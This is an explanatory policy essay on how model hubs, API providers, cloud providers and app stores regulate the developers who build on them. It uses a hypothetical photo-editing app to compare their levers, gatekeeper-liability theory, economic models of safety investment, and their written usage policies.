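# Model-hosting platforms as de facto safety regulators of the developers who build on them

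## Hosts, deployers and the powers one has over the other

Most companies that sell products built on artificial intelligence (AI) did not train the model they use, and many do not own the computers that run it. They get the model from one company, rent servers from another and reach their customers through a third. A "host" is any company whose service a developer needs to obtain, run or distribute an AI model. A "deployer" is the developer or company that builds a product on a model and offers it to users. Hosts write rules, many of them about safety, for what deployers may do with their services, and can cut off deployers that break them.

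There are four kinds of host. A model hub is a site where anyone can upload and download models. Hugging Face is the largest, and Civitai specialises in models that generate images. An API provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs a model on its own servers and lets deployers' programs send requests to it through an application programming interface (API). A cloud provider, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out servers on which customers run whatever software they choose. An app store, such as Apple's or Google's, delivers the finished product to people's phones.

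One company can fill several of these roles at once. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenRouter, which the payments company Stripe bought, is a single interface to more than 400 hosted models, and Hugging Face offers a similar service. GitHub is a general code-sharing site that also carries AI models, which is why *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) studies it alongside Hugging Face and Civitai. A company's power over a deployer depends on which of its services the deployer uses.

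### One app and its four hosts

In a hypothetical case, two developers want to sell a photo-editing app that removes backgrounds, retouches faces and shows users how they would look in different clothes. The clothing feature needs a model that repaints a chosen part of a photograph, and the same model can paint bare skin where the clothes were. This makes the app dual-use, meaning that it has a harmless purpose but its functions also allow serious abuse. In this case, the abuse is making sexual images of real people without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII).

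The developers first find and download a suitable model from a model hub. The hub can see the model's files, its author's description, the number of downloads and the accounts of logged-in users, but it cannot see the app, which the developers have not built yet. It could have refused to carry the model, hidden it from search or required proof of identity before the download.

Next they rent servers from a cloud provider and copy the model onto them. The cloud provider knows who pays the bill, how many machines are running and how much data goes in and out. It does not normally look at the photographs, and most customers would object if it did, so it is likely to learn of abuse from an outside complaint. It can stop the app by shutting down the machines, but that disables the background remover as well as the clothes-removal feature.

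The developers also want users to be able to type instructions such as "make the sky darker", and they send these to an API provider. This host sees the most, because every instruction, photograph and result passes through its servers, tied to an API key, the code that identifies the paying customer. It can refuse individual requests or cancel the key. But it usually knows only who the deployer is, not who the user is, and it can't see anything the developers run on their own rented servers.

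The app store comes last, and its reviewers check the app before anyone can install it. They see the screens, the sales description and whatever the app does on the day they try it. But the model runs on a server elsewhere, and the developers can change how that server behaves after approval without sending the store a new version. The store can reject the app, demand changes or remove it later. Removal stops new installations, but installed copies generally keep working as long as their servers do, and the developers could offer the same editor on a website.

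So the host that tries out the finished product never inspects the model, and the host that carries the model never meets the product.

### The levers

A host can do more than admit or expel developers. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* argued early on that an "all-or-nothing" view of openness ignores context, and that "more levers of control" would allow sharing with less risk of misuse. The table gives the usual position for each kind of host, though individual companies differ.

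| Lever | Model hub | API provider | Cloud provider | App store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review before admission | Rarely | For some customers or models | Mostly identity and payment checks | Yes |
| Contract terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gating | Yes, often run by the model's author | Yes | Yes, for models in its catalogue | Mainly age limits |
| Monitoring | Files, descriptions, user reports | Requests and results | Accounts, usage, complaints | New versions, customer reviews, complaints |
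| Search ranking | Yes | Seldom relevant | Only within a catalogue | Yes |
| Suspension and removal | Model or account | Key or account | Servers or account | App or developer account |

Review before admission is the app store's main lever, and hubs largely do without it. Hugging Face moves the work to the uploader. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, an archived record of the rules, users must take "appropriate steps" before uploading to minimise the risk that anyone could use the content to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. (ConductAtlas' index labels this clause as one for Australian users, although its summary applies it to everybody.)

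All four kinds of host have contract terms, usually including an acceptable-use policy, which lists what customers may not do. These policies have to deal with tools that have more than one use. GitHub bans projects that are designed to make NCII with AI or that encourage making it, and it judges each project in context, including how its owner has configured and marketed it. Our two developers' app would probably pass if they advertised it for trying on jackets and fail if they advertised it for undressing people, even with the same model.

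Gating means making access depend on a condition, such as an application, proof of identity or accepted terms. Hugging Face provides the tools for this, but the model's author normally decides whether to use them by switching on access requests. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation*, in its pages on gated collections, explains that the owner can accept or reject each applicant and withdraw access later. A cloud provider may require only a click to accept a licence. According to AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, a user who accepts a model's licence can by default both use the model and fine-tune it (train it further for a new purpose), although the customer's own administrator can forbid fine-tuning.

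Monitoring varies most because it depends on what passes through a host's machines. An API provider can scan each request automatically, while a hub has only the files and the text around them, which can mislead. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* describes a model whose file name didn't suggest pornography, though it sat in a directory full of models clearly meant for it. Hubs therefore rely on users to report problems. Under Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, anyone can report a repository (the folder that holds a model and its files) as an ethical or legal problem, and the report opens a public discussion. This makes the process visible, but it also alerts anyone who wants to save a copy before a possible removal.

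A milder measure than removal is for a hub or an app store to leave a product up but make it hard to find in search. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) lists "Unranking the Content" among the measures in the 10 April 2025 version of the hub's policy. The same policy lets Hugging Face disable or remove content and suspend or close accounts. Every kind of host has some form of suspension and removal, but their effect depends on where the model is running.

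### How long control lasts

Running a trained model to get a result is known as inference. In hosted inference, the model stays on the host's servers, and each use requires a new request, which the host can refuse. If an API provider cancels the photo app's key, the next instruction a user types returns an error. The developers can look for another provider, which is known as displacement, but they can't keep using the first provider's model.

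Anyone who has a model's open weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it on suitable hardware without further involvement from the host or the original developer. A hub that deletes the weights prevents future downloads from its own pages, but existing copies keep working and send back no record of their use. The licence may still forbid certain uses, but somebody has to discover the breach and go to court over it. Deleted models can also be made public again elsewhere. 404 Media reported in *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* that users saved models that Civitai was banning and uploaded them to Hugging Face.

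Deployers who never keep a copy of the weights are a partial exception. Their software downloads the weights from the hub each time it starts. Hugging Face describes ready-made software packages for Dell customers that work this way and need an access token for gated models. If the model is removed or its author withdraws access, the deployer's software can't load it at the next restart. Keeping a copy removes both this risk and the hub's power over the deployer.

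A Space, which falls between hosted inference and open weights, is a demo on Hugging Face that visitors use in their browser. The hub often runs the program behind it. Hugging Face's *Spaces Overview* distinguishes static Spaces, which are plain web pages, from Gradio and Docker Spaces, which run on the hub's computers and generally require a paid plan. Free accounts can still host up to two Gradio Spaces on a shared pool of graphics processors, which the hub assigns to each demo as needed, according to *Spaces ZeroGPU*. The hub is in effect a cloud provider for the demos it runs, and it can end them at once by withdrawing the computer.

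What survives the shutdown of a Space depends on its settings. Anyone can copy the code of a public Space, while a "protected" one lets the public use the app but keeps the code private. Someone who has copied a Space must still find hardware to run it and replace any secret API keys, which are not copied. A Space may also be only an interface to a model on another company's servers, in which case that company can switch it off too.

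A case from 2022 shows both sorts of control. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on more than 130 million posts from a notoriously hateful section of the forum 4chan and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. As Gorwa and Veale recount, visitors could download it with a single click or try it in a "playground" on the site. Three days later Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, proposed as a compromise that the model could stay if Kilcher added disclaimers and disabled the playground and one-click deployment. This would have ended hosted use but left the file available to people with the skill to run it. The staff eventually blocked access altogether, which closed the playground to everyone but did not affect copies that people had already downloaded.

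### Regulators without a mandate

Hugging Face had no content policy that covered GPT-4chan when Kilcher uploaded it. Its staff worked out a rule on the model's public discussion page and then applied it. In doing so, the company acted as a de facto regulator, meaning a private body that sets rules for others, monitors compliance and enforces the rules without a legal mandate. A host that publishes a policy but never checks compliance only sets rules, so a policy's wording is weak evidence that the host regulates anything.

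A legislature tells a public regulator what to regulate and for what purpose, and courts can stop the regulator when it goes further. A host's authority comes from a contract that it drafted itself, and the contract can be very open-ended. ConductAtlas' *Discretionary ML-Related Content Moderation* notes that Hugging Face may act on content outside its listed categories if it decides that developments in AI have created new risks, without saying beforehand what those risks might be. A fixed list would soon be out of date, which is a fair reason for such a clause, but the clause also means that uploaders cannot know all the rules in advance.

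The next difference is due process, which includes notice, reasons, a chance to reply and an independent appeal. ConductAtlas reads Hugging Face's terms of service as allowing removal at the company's sole discretion, without specifying notice or appeal. Under the content policy, however, a user can email a complaint, which Hugging Face undertakes to review, or go to a certified out-of-court dispute settlement body. The first review is still done by the company that made the decision.

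Hosts also lack powers of investigation. A public regulator can often demand documents, inspect premises and question people under threat of penalty. A host can examine what is on its own machines and ask a deployer questions, and if the answers are bad, its sanction is to stop doing business with the deployer. The cloud provider in the example cannot make the API provider hand over the photo app's requests, even though those requests, combined with the cloud provider's own records, might show plainly what the app is for. However, a host can cut off a service in minutes, and it is then up to the deployer to object.

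### The largest hub and its prospective owner

On 3 September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the price as $12,930,300,000 in the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026). He wrote that the hub had more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets, 1 million applications and 18 million users. SiliconANGLE gave a lower figure of more than 13 million developers. About $11.9 billion would go to shareholders and up to $1 billion to retaining employees, according to secwatch.observer's summary of Nvidia's regulatory filing, *NVIDIA to acquire Hugging Face for ~$11.9B; close expected H1 2027* (2026).

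The deal has not closed. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026) reported on 4 December that it still needed regulatory clearance. According to Stan's *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (2026), the US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use the hub to hurt rivals. The inquiry concerns competition, but it also bears on safety rules, because a ban from a platform carries weight only if developers find the platform hard to do without.

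Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), which tracks whether Nvidia keeps its promises about openness, lists four: the hub will stay open to the whole AI ecosystem, anyone can still upload and download the models they choose, the hub will support other makers' chips, and nobody will have to use Nvidia's computing hardware. The first three are in the filing. The fourth depends on Huang's word, and he left the chief executive's post on 12 November before returning on 1 December. Delangue says the leadership change did not derail the plan. He told CNBC, in remarks quoted by DW, that the aim is an "independently neutral platform" within Nvidia. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) leaves open whether Nvidia will use its ownership to steer developers.

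None of the four promises covers how Hugging Face will moderate uploads. The second comes closest, but taken literally it fits poorly with a policy that lets the hub remove models. In the announcement, Huang addresses safety in general terms, writing that open models can help AI advance safely and listing safety among the things that Nvidia's engineering could help improve. Hugging Face can easily change the policy. According to ConductAtlas, a new version binds anyone still using the site ten days after Hugging Face posts it.

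## Theory: when a host has the means and the motive to regulate

A host that can rewrite its own rules protects people only while it has both the means and a reason to stop harmful products. Legal scholars study these two conditions under the name gatekeeper liability, which means holding a third party responsible for wrongdoing that it did not commit but could have prevented. In *Gatekeepers*, Kraakman (1986) asked when the law should do this, using examples such as accountants whose clients commit fraud. In the photo-app example, the wrongdoer would be a developer who sells fake nude images of real people, and the possible gatekeepers are the app's four hosts.

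### Kraakman's conditions

Kraakman set four conditions for gatekeeper liability, and *A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) applies them to internet companies. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must not be enough to deter it. Second, the gatekeeper's own incentives to prevent it must be missing or too weak. Third, the gatekeeper must be able and willing to prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer prefers and whatever alternatives the market offers. Fourth, legal rules must be able to make the gatekeeper detect it at reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered harm to innocent third parties, since policing can damage a gatekeeper's dealings with everyone else.

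Whether penalties deter depends more on the deployer than on the host. A bank that builds a chatbot on an API has assets, a regulator and a reputation, so the law can punish it directly. The seller of a nudify app may be anonymous or abroad. According to *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* (2023), small developers with bad data practices rarely face sanctions, and journalists and regulators seldom notice them. The case for regulating such developers through a host is strong, whatever kind of host it is.

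Hosts differ in how reliably they can prevent misuse. A model hub has the least control because it can't recall copies that people have downloaded. An API provider can end all use of its own model, and a ban is most effective when no substitute does the job as well. A cloud provider's refusal matters most for jobs so large that few companies have the hardware for them, and less for an image model that runs on one graphics card. An app store's ban works best on phones that accept apps from no other store, but even there developers can replace the app with a website.

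Detection is easiest for API providers, which already handle every request, and app stores already pay reviewers. A hub would have to run each model with many different prompts to learn what it can do, and a cloud provider would have to read its customers' code or data. API providers therefore make the best gatekeepers by Kraakman's tests, at least for models that are hard to replace, and hubs make the worst.

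Kraakman also distinguished several roles. A bouncer turns away people who fail a simple test, a whistleblower alerts the authorities, and a chaperone watches and influences a client over a long relationship. A hub that blocks an account acts as a bouncer. An API provider has the continuing relationship that a chaperone needs, but a chaperone must also understand what it is watching. Zittrain thought that was a lot to ask of companies that ran message boards.

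Badly designed liability rules can even discourage hosts from monitoring what they carry. Zittrain recounts two American defamation cases. In 1991 a court treated the online service CompuServe as a passive distributor, like a bookseller, and found it not liable for a newsletter it carried. In 1995 another court held its competitor Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy had promised to screen messages. That promise left Prodigy worse off than CompuServe, until Congress overrode the ruling in 1996. *Marketplace for AI Models* (2020) describes a similar incentive for sites that trade in models, which may keep the legal status of a mere platform, and so minimise their liability, by avoiding strict control over their sellers.

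*The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability* (Van Loo, 2020) describes how the law in consumer protection, employment and several other fields tends to make large companies liable when they fail to police the outside businesses they work with. *The New Gatekeepers* (Van Loo, 2020) explains that these companies must write inspection rights into their contracts with third parties, and must pressure or punish those that break the rules. This gives regulators with small budgets a useful tool, but a poorly designed version would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". Hosts that moderate without any legal mandate already have some of that authority.

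### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

Gorwa and Veale think that hubs, despite their weaknesses, could serve as a "regulatory access point". Many developers get their models from a few sites, and a government or campaign group can pressure those sites far more easily than it can trace every uploader. They doubt whether hubs have the staff and expertise to use this position carefully and fairly, because a model is harder to assess than a social media post.

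One difficulty is that a model can contain content that nobody can see by looking at the file. Researchers found that GPT-J, the language model Kilcher used to build GPT-4chan, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. A model can also combine scattered facts from its training data into something new, such as a biography of a private person. The hub often doesn't have the training data, and even if it did, the problem might appear only once the model had combined the facts.

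A model is also a tool, and Gorwa and Veale set out three ways to judge one. A hub can judge a model by its intended use, as stated in the description; its realised use, once evidence of misuse arrives; or its potential use, meaning anything it could do. These correspond roughly to the legal standards of intent, knowledge and strict liability. The photo app's repainting model would pass the intended-use test if its author described it as a tool for trying on clothes. It would fail the realised-use test if the hub received proof that people were using it to undress strangers. A hub that judged models by potential use would have to remove almost every good repainting model, including those used to restore old photographs.

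The cases that Gorwa and Veale studied, from 2018 to 2023, show hosts moving between these standards. In 2018 GitHub apparently put a face-swapping project behind a login, then dropped the restriction the next year, although the tool was well known for making fake pornography. In 2019 GitHub quickly removed copies of DeepNude, a program whose only function was to digitally undress women in photos, but copycat versions were still on the site in late 2023.

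GitHub's other disputes show the drawbacks of removing too much. In October 2020 it took down youtube-dl, a program for downloading videos, after a complaint from the American recording industry. It restored the program on legal advice and set up a $1 million fund to defend developers against similar claims. In 2021 it removed code that demonstrated an attack on email software made by Microsoft, GitHub's owner. Security researchers routinely publish such code once a fix exists, and they protested. GitHub then settled on a narrower rule covering active attacks that use its servers.

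A host that can remove abusive models can also remove satire. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently made the Chinese leader Xi Jinping sing. Its staff cited a third party's licence for the underlying software, which banned "religious and political activities". After a Chinese complaint about similar voice models in 2021, GitHub seems to have left many of them available outside China.

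Civitai opened in late 2022 with almost no moderation. By the middle of 2023 it had banned sexual depictions of real people, but a human checked a model's new images only if someone had marked the model as representing a real person or a minor. This gave people planning abuse a reason to leave their models unmarked. Other users reacted to the new policy by downloading models of celebrities before Civitai could delete them.

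From these cases Gorwa and Veale draw four industry practices, and they find limits to each:

- **Friction** makes a model harder to reach, through login walls, click-through contracts or the loss of a demo. It puts off casual users. But hubs did not verify the contact details that people entered, which could make the exercise "friction theatre".
- **Custom licences** forbid listed uses. One family of them, OpenRAIL, went from 0.54% of Hugging Face's model repositories in September 2022 to 9.81% four months later. Their terms are hard to apply (when is a fake image "realistic"?), and the job of enforcing them tends to fall to the hub.
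- **Added safety features**, such as filters on prompts and results, work while the model runs on the host's servers. Someone who downloads the model and its code can usually delete them.
- **Open policy-making**, as in the public argument over GPT-4chan, lets users see and challenge the reasons for a decision. A hub can't hold such a debate over every disputed upload.

Gorwa and Veale's main proposal is for hubs to publish templates for "evidence packs" that show outsiders what proof a complaint needs. Researchers and victims' organisations would then share the work of testing, and the hub would have firmer evidence to act on. This would not help with a network that has no central operator, and Gorwa and Veale mention Shoggoth, a model-sharing system built to resist moderation. In 2006, Zittrain described how music-sharing networks had escaped control in the same way, by no longer relying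 on central services that a court could shut down.

### What a cloud provider could do

The case for using cloud providers as gatekeepers rests on the size of the largest AI systems. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) argue in *Governing Through the Cloud* that training and running these systems takes so many specialised chips that a few companies can monitor them on a regulator's behalf. They describe four capacities in which those companies could act.

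| Capacity | What the provider would have to do | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Protect buildings, hardware and networks against theft of models and sabotage | Good enough against opportunists, but not against well-funded experts |
| Record keeping | Store who the customers are and how much computing they use | High, and already common |
| Verification | Check identities, tell training from inference, and estimate the computing used | Likely for very large jobs; checking the data or code means reading it |
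| Enforcement | Cut off an account, or only a particular model | Easy for an account; impossible for one model without seeing customers' code or data |

The last row shows why the cloud provider in the photo-app example could stop the undressing only by stopping the background remover too. For now, a provider that wants to block only the harmful use has to give up some of its customers' privacy. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let customers prove facts about a job without revealing its contents.

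Their plan is also narrower than its title might suggest. It covers only the most capable models and excludes services that offer ready-made models, which are most of what an API provider sells. A small nudify app would use far too little computing to attract attention. Large customers could try to evade the checks by moving to a country with laxer rules or by splitting a job among several providers. The plan calls for standardised reporting to counter such splitting. It also needs a government to set thresholds and receive reports. Its worked example is a 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A cloud provider can still enforce its own terms without such an order, but its motives then matter more.

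### When a host will act

A simple inequality, offered here only as an illustration, puts the motives side by side. A host acts against a deployer when

*L + R > F + E*

where *L* is the expected liability from doing nothing (the chance of a penalty times its size), *R* is the expected loss of reputation, *F* is the fees that the host would lose and *E* is the cost of enforcement, including the cost of finding the problem.

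Suppose that an abusive app pays its cloud provider $40,000 a year, and that investigating and removing it would cost $10,000. The provider estimates a 1% chance of a $1 million penalty, which makes *L* $10,000, and puts *R* at $15,000. Doing nothing then costs $25,000 and acting costs $50,000, so the provider keeps the app. If a newspaper names the provider and *R* rises to $60,000, the provider removes the app, even though it is no more harmful than before. The victims' losses affect the provider's decision only to the extent that a court or the press turns them into losses for the provider.

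The terms differ by host. A hub earns little or nothing from a typical free upload, so *F* is small, but *E* is large because somebody has to find the upload among millions. An app store that takes a share of subscriptions earns money from a popular abusive app for as long as the app stays up. A host can also reduce *L* by contract. In the voice-app market, *Voice App Developer Experiences with Alexa and Google Assistant* describes platforms that push liability down to developers, and says the platforms' best strategy is to accept as little liability as they can without provoking new regulation. Those developers seldom face penalties either, so hardly anyone has a reason to be careful.

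Formal models of online shops support this worry about fees. *The Evolution of Trust under Institutional Moral Hazard* (2025) assumes a platform that labels sellers as good or bad and earns from the sales of both. If accurate labels cost nothing, the platform earns the most by labelling every good seller correctly. Its profit is then the same whether it labels none of the bad sellers as good or some of them, up to a certain rate, so it has no financial reason to stop mislabelling them entirely. *Insight into China's Economically Motivated Adulteration Risk* (2023) models a food marketplace that takes a percentage of sales, which it adjusts to the legal penalty for adulteration. When the penalty is very low, sellers adulterate aggressively and the marketplace takes the largest share it can. The paper recommends higher penalties and antitrust scrutiny of the marketplace. Neither model concerns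 AI, but an app store that profits from a nudify app's subscriptions is in much the same position.

### Who pays for safety

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models the developer of a general AI model and the deployer that adapts it. It extends an earlier bargaining model, *Fine-Tuning Games* (2023), by adding a regulator that can set a minimum level of safety for either company. The developer first brings the product to safety level *x*, and the deployer then raises it to *y*. Safer products earn more, and each company's costs rise with the square of the safety it adds.

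In their simplest example, all the constants equal 1. If the companies split the revenue equally, the developer's profit is *y*/2 − *x*² and the deployer's is *y*/2 − (*y* − *x*)². Without regulation, each does best by contributing 0.25, the product reaches a safety level of 0.5, and each earns 0.1875. Suppose a regulator then requires the deployer alone to reach 0.49. The developer can contribute nothing, because the deployer must make up the difference. Safety falls to 0.49, the developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the deployer's falls to 0.0049.

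The loss of safety here is tiny, but Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, some weak minimum for deployers always lowers safety when the two companies share revenue. The effect grows with the developer's share of revenue. Minimums for both companies can instead raise safety substantially. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the deployer 1, safety doubles and each company earns 0.25. Both would have liked this deal without a regulator, but they couldn't rely on each other to keep it, because the deployer would gain by cutting its contribution after the developer had made its own.

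*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) finds that minimum safety standards do not backfire. It models one provider and several competing deployers, who bargain with the provider over fees. Accidents become rarer as either side collects more safety-training data, along a curve like those measured for model performance. Only deployers pay for accidents, but the provider can charge more for a safer model. When the provider invests more in safety, deployers cut back, but never enough to lower the total. A minimum standard on either side therefore never reduces safety, although one that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market or make deployers give up the model. Tsoy attributes the disagreement with Laufer and colleagues to their model's simpler cost function and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

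In Tsoy's analysis, competition makes deployers spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work benefits every deployer but it captures only part of the gain through bargaining. If real markets work this way, an API provider that relies on contract terms to make its deployers careful may be neglecting the cheapest way to improve safety, which is to make its own model safer.

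Both models assume that regulators enforce standards perfectly, and Tsoy excludes catastrophic risks. More importantly for hosts, both assume that safety is profitable for the deployer, through higher revenue or fewer accidents. That assumption fits a travel agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice, but not a nudify app, which sells the harm itself and injures people who are not its customers. Better incentives to invest in safety won't reform such a business, so the host's remaining option is to remove it.

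### What a removal achieves

How much harm a removal prevents depends on where the users go. Another illustrative formula gives the share of harm averted as

*1 − s × r*

where *s* is the share of use that moves elsewhere and *r* is how harmful that use is in its new place, relative to before. The formula assumes that the remaining use stops.

If 60% of use moves (*s* = 0.6) and is as harmful as before (*r* = 1), the removal averts 40% of the harm. If the new host has no filters and answers no complaints, each use might do 50% more harm (*r* = 1.5). The same removal then averts only 10%, because 0.6 × 1.5 is 0.9. If 80% of use moves and *r* is still 1.5, total harm rises by 20%, because 0.8 × 1.5 is 1.2. The break-even point is *r* = 1/*s*, so when 80% of use moves to a competitor, removal reduces total harm only if that use becomes less than 1.25 times as harmful as before.

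Neither *s* nor *r* appears in the inequality that determines whether a host acts, because once a nudify app moves to another company's servers, the first host no longer risks lawsuits or bad press over the harm it causes. The host has the same reason to remove the app whether the app's users give up or move somewhere worse. It may also leave up an app whose removal would do a great deal of good, because the app is profitable and nobody has complained.

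Both *s* and *r* could plausibly be high or low. Downloaded copies and rival hosts raise *s*, but users who wanted only a free one-click tool may not bother to look for another, which lowers it. The new place may be less supervised, which raises *r*, or smaller and harder to use, which lowers it. Publicity can also bring in new users, whom the formula ignores. When an artist complained to Civitai about a model that imitated his style, users made more of them, and Civitai announced a contest for the best imitation. Both numbers probably differ between a nudify app and a hateful chatbot, and between a hub and an API provider. Theory can't determine their sizes, which have to be measured from what users did after actual bans.

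## What the written rules require

A host can remove a product for misuse only if the product breaks one of the host's rules. Hosts write three main kinds of rule. A purpose ban forbids making or using something for a harmful end, such as harassment. A capability ban forbids products that can do a certain thing, whatever their makers intended. A safeguard duty requires the deployer to take a protective measure, such as adding a filter or a button for reporting abuse.

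The photo app from the earlier example could break any of these three kinds of rule. To enforce a purpose ban, the host has to work out what the developers or their users intended. To enforce a capability ban, the host has to test the app, which fails if a tester can get it to produce a nude picture of a clothed person. Safeguard duties are the easiest to check superficially, because a reviewer can confirm in seconds that the app has a report button, though not that anyone reads the reports.

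The table compares six sets of terms: Hugging Face's content policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions* and related records; Apple's *App Review Guidelines* with later amendments; Google Play's rules, mainly *Inappropriate Content* and *AI-Generated Content*; OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026); Anthropic's *Usage Policy*; and the facial recognition and customer clauses in Microsoft's Azure cloud terms.

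| Host | What it bans | What a deployer must do | Who checks | Penalties and appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Content designed for cyberattacks; malicious code; sexual content that involves minors or lacks consent | Reduce the risk of misuse for child exploitation or pro-terror material before uploading | Staff, often after user reports | Removal or account closure; complaint by email or to an outside settlement body |
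| Apple | Pornography, including apps that generate nudity; hidden features | Filter content, take reports, block abusers, prevent NCII | Apple before release; the developer must police content afterwards | Removal or loss of developer account; a written plan can win the account back |
| Google Play | Apps that claim to undress people; sexual deepfakes; creation of malicious code | Prevent forbidden output; offer reporting inside the app | Google, before and after release | Removal, loss of advertising and payments; appeal |
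| OpenAI | A list of harmful uses, including NCII and cyberattacks | Have a human review high-stakes actions | OpenAI, through automated and manual monitoring | Loss of access or other penalties; appeal |
| Anthropic | A list of harmful uses, including tools for making NCII; all sexually explicit content | Have a qualified person review high-risk advice and decisions; disclose the use of AI | Anthropic's Safeguards Team | Warning, restricted access, suspension or termination; the policy sets out no appeal |
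| Microsoft Azure | Use of its facial recognition by or for US police departments | Make sure that users of the customer's product follow the terms | The clause names nobody | Immediate suspension; the clause mentions no appeal |

### Which hosts rely on which rules

Hugging Face's rules mostly prohibit particular purposes. Its 2023 policy rewrite made consent a core value and favored letting users and model authors settle their own disputes, with staff "intervening only when necessary" (*Announcing our new Community Policy*, 2023). This approach suits a site with few reviewers and millions of files, but it leaves much of the policy's meaning to be decided case by case.

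App stores rely more on banning certain capabilities and requiring safeguards, since their reviewers can try the finished product. Apple requires any app with user-generated content to filter objectionable material, let users report it and block abusers, and publish contact details. If an app sends personal data to another company's AI, the developer must tell users and get explicit permission.

Apple tightened its rule on user content twice in 2026. In June, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026), it began requiring developers to remove forbidden content that Apple finds and to submit a plan for improvement. Apple may remove the app if the response is unsatisfactory. In autumn, Apple's developer news page *Siri AI is now open to all developers* clarified that the rule covers nonconsensual intimate imagery (NCII), including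 AI-generated images, and that developers must prevent it as well as take it down. The update also created a separate guideline for bait-and-switch apps, which show reviewers one set of features and reveal another after approval. The photo app could easily do this through its remote server.

Google Play bans apps that claim to undress people or see through clothing, even if the developer labels them as pranks. Because the rule covers the claim itself, a reviewer can reject such an app without checking whether it works. The store's AI policy adds duties for apps that generate content but exempts some limited uses, such as an email program that suggests drafts. The policy clearly covers a photo editor that makes new images from old ones.

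In *Ensuring Safety in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, Aquino (2026) told developers to give Google's reviewers accounts that open every AI feature, including those behind a paywall or limited to certain countries, and to keep records of the harmful prompts they have tried. Google also holds developers responsible for their adverts. If an advert on any platform promises nudification, Google can act against the app even if the app can't do it. Even so, Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026) reported that both companies were still offering such apps in April 2026.

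API providers have the longest lists of purpose bans, which makes sense because they can read the requests. Anthropic's policy, which ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, bans several kinds of hacking but allows security research that the system's owner has authorised. A request to find a flaw in a website may therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on whether the customer has the owner's permission. The policy also bans all sexually explicit content, so Anthropic does not have to find out whether the person in it consented.

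Both API providers require extra safeguards for decisions that could seriously affect someone's life. Under Anthropic's rules, an insurer can let the model approve and pay a claim in full without human review, where the law permits. If the model recommends refusing the claim or paying only part of it, a qualified person with the authority to change the outcome must first review the recommendation. The insurer must also tell the customer that AI was involved, but doesn't have to say which company's AI it was. OpenAI forbids automating high-stakes actions in areas such as credit, housing and employment without human review. Neither company can easily verify compliance from the requests alone, because the human review happens at the insurer or bank.

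OpenAI used to examine developers' products before they launched. Its changelog records that in October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their applications. It switched to monitoring for violations. This is much easier for honest developers, but OpenAI may not learn about a harmful product until people are already using it. OpenAI also bans "unsolicited safety testing", so outside researchers who want to test its safeguards need permission.

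These rules are contract terms, and the companies can relax them for selected customers. OpenAI may grant partners exceptions case by case, and Anthropic may agree to different restrictions with some government customers if it considers the remaining safeguards adequate.

### A ban on one kind of customer

Microsoft's rule on police facial recognition shows how precise a contract term can be. It bars police departments in the United States from using Azure's facial recognition services, and it bars all customers from allowing the services to be used "by or for" such a department. The words "or for" extend the ban to contractors working on a department's behalf. A breach can lead to immediate suspension.

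To apply this rule, Microsoft needs to know who the customer is and who it works for, but doesn't have to judge anyone's intentions or test any software. Anthropic's rules on law enforcement require more interpretation. They forbid using its models to make or suggest decisions in criminal justice but allow police to use them for legal research, so someone has to decide when research becomes suggesting a decision.

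This precision also makes the clause narrow. It covers only Microsoft's own facial recognition services, so it would not stop a police department from running another company's face-matching model on rented Azure servers. It doesn't mention federal agencies or police forces abroad either. If a contractor concealed its client, Microsoft would not know that the rule was being broken.

### How terms pass down a chain

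Cloud providers often sell access to models made by other companies, so their customers may have to follow both the provider's rules and the model maker's. For certain models, AWS customers must accept the model's own licence before they can use it. Anthropic's policy applies to customers who reach its model, Claude, through cloud providers and authorised resellers, and to the end users of the products those customers build.

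Suppose the photo-app developers get Claude through a cloud provider and use it to interpret typed instructions. A user who asks the app to undress a neighbour breaks Anthropic's policy, perhaps without knowing that Anthropic is involved. The developers can also be held responsible. On Azure, for example, Microsoft requires customers to ensure that anyone who uses their product complies with Microsoft's terms and the law.

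Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI has required platforms to get its approval before giving third parties direct access to its models, according to its *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026). An app that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval. A general interface to many companies' models, such as OpenRouter, would seem to need it, while the photo app would not.

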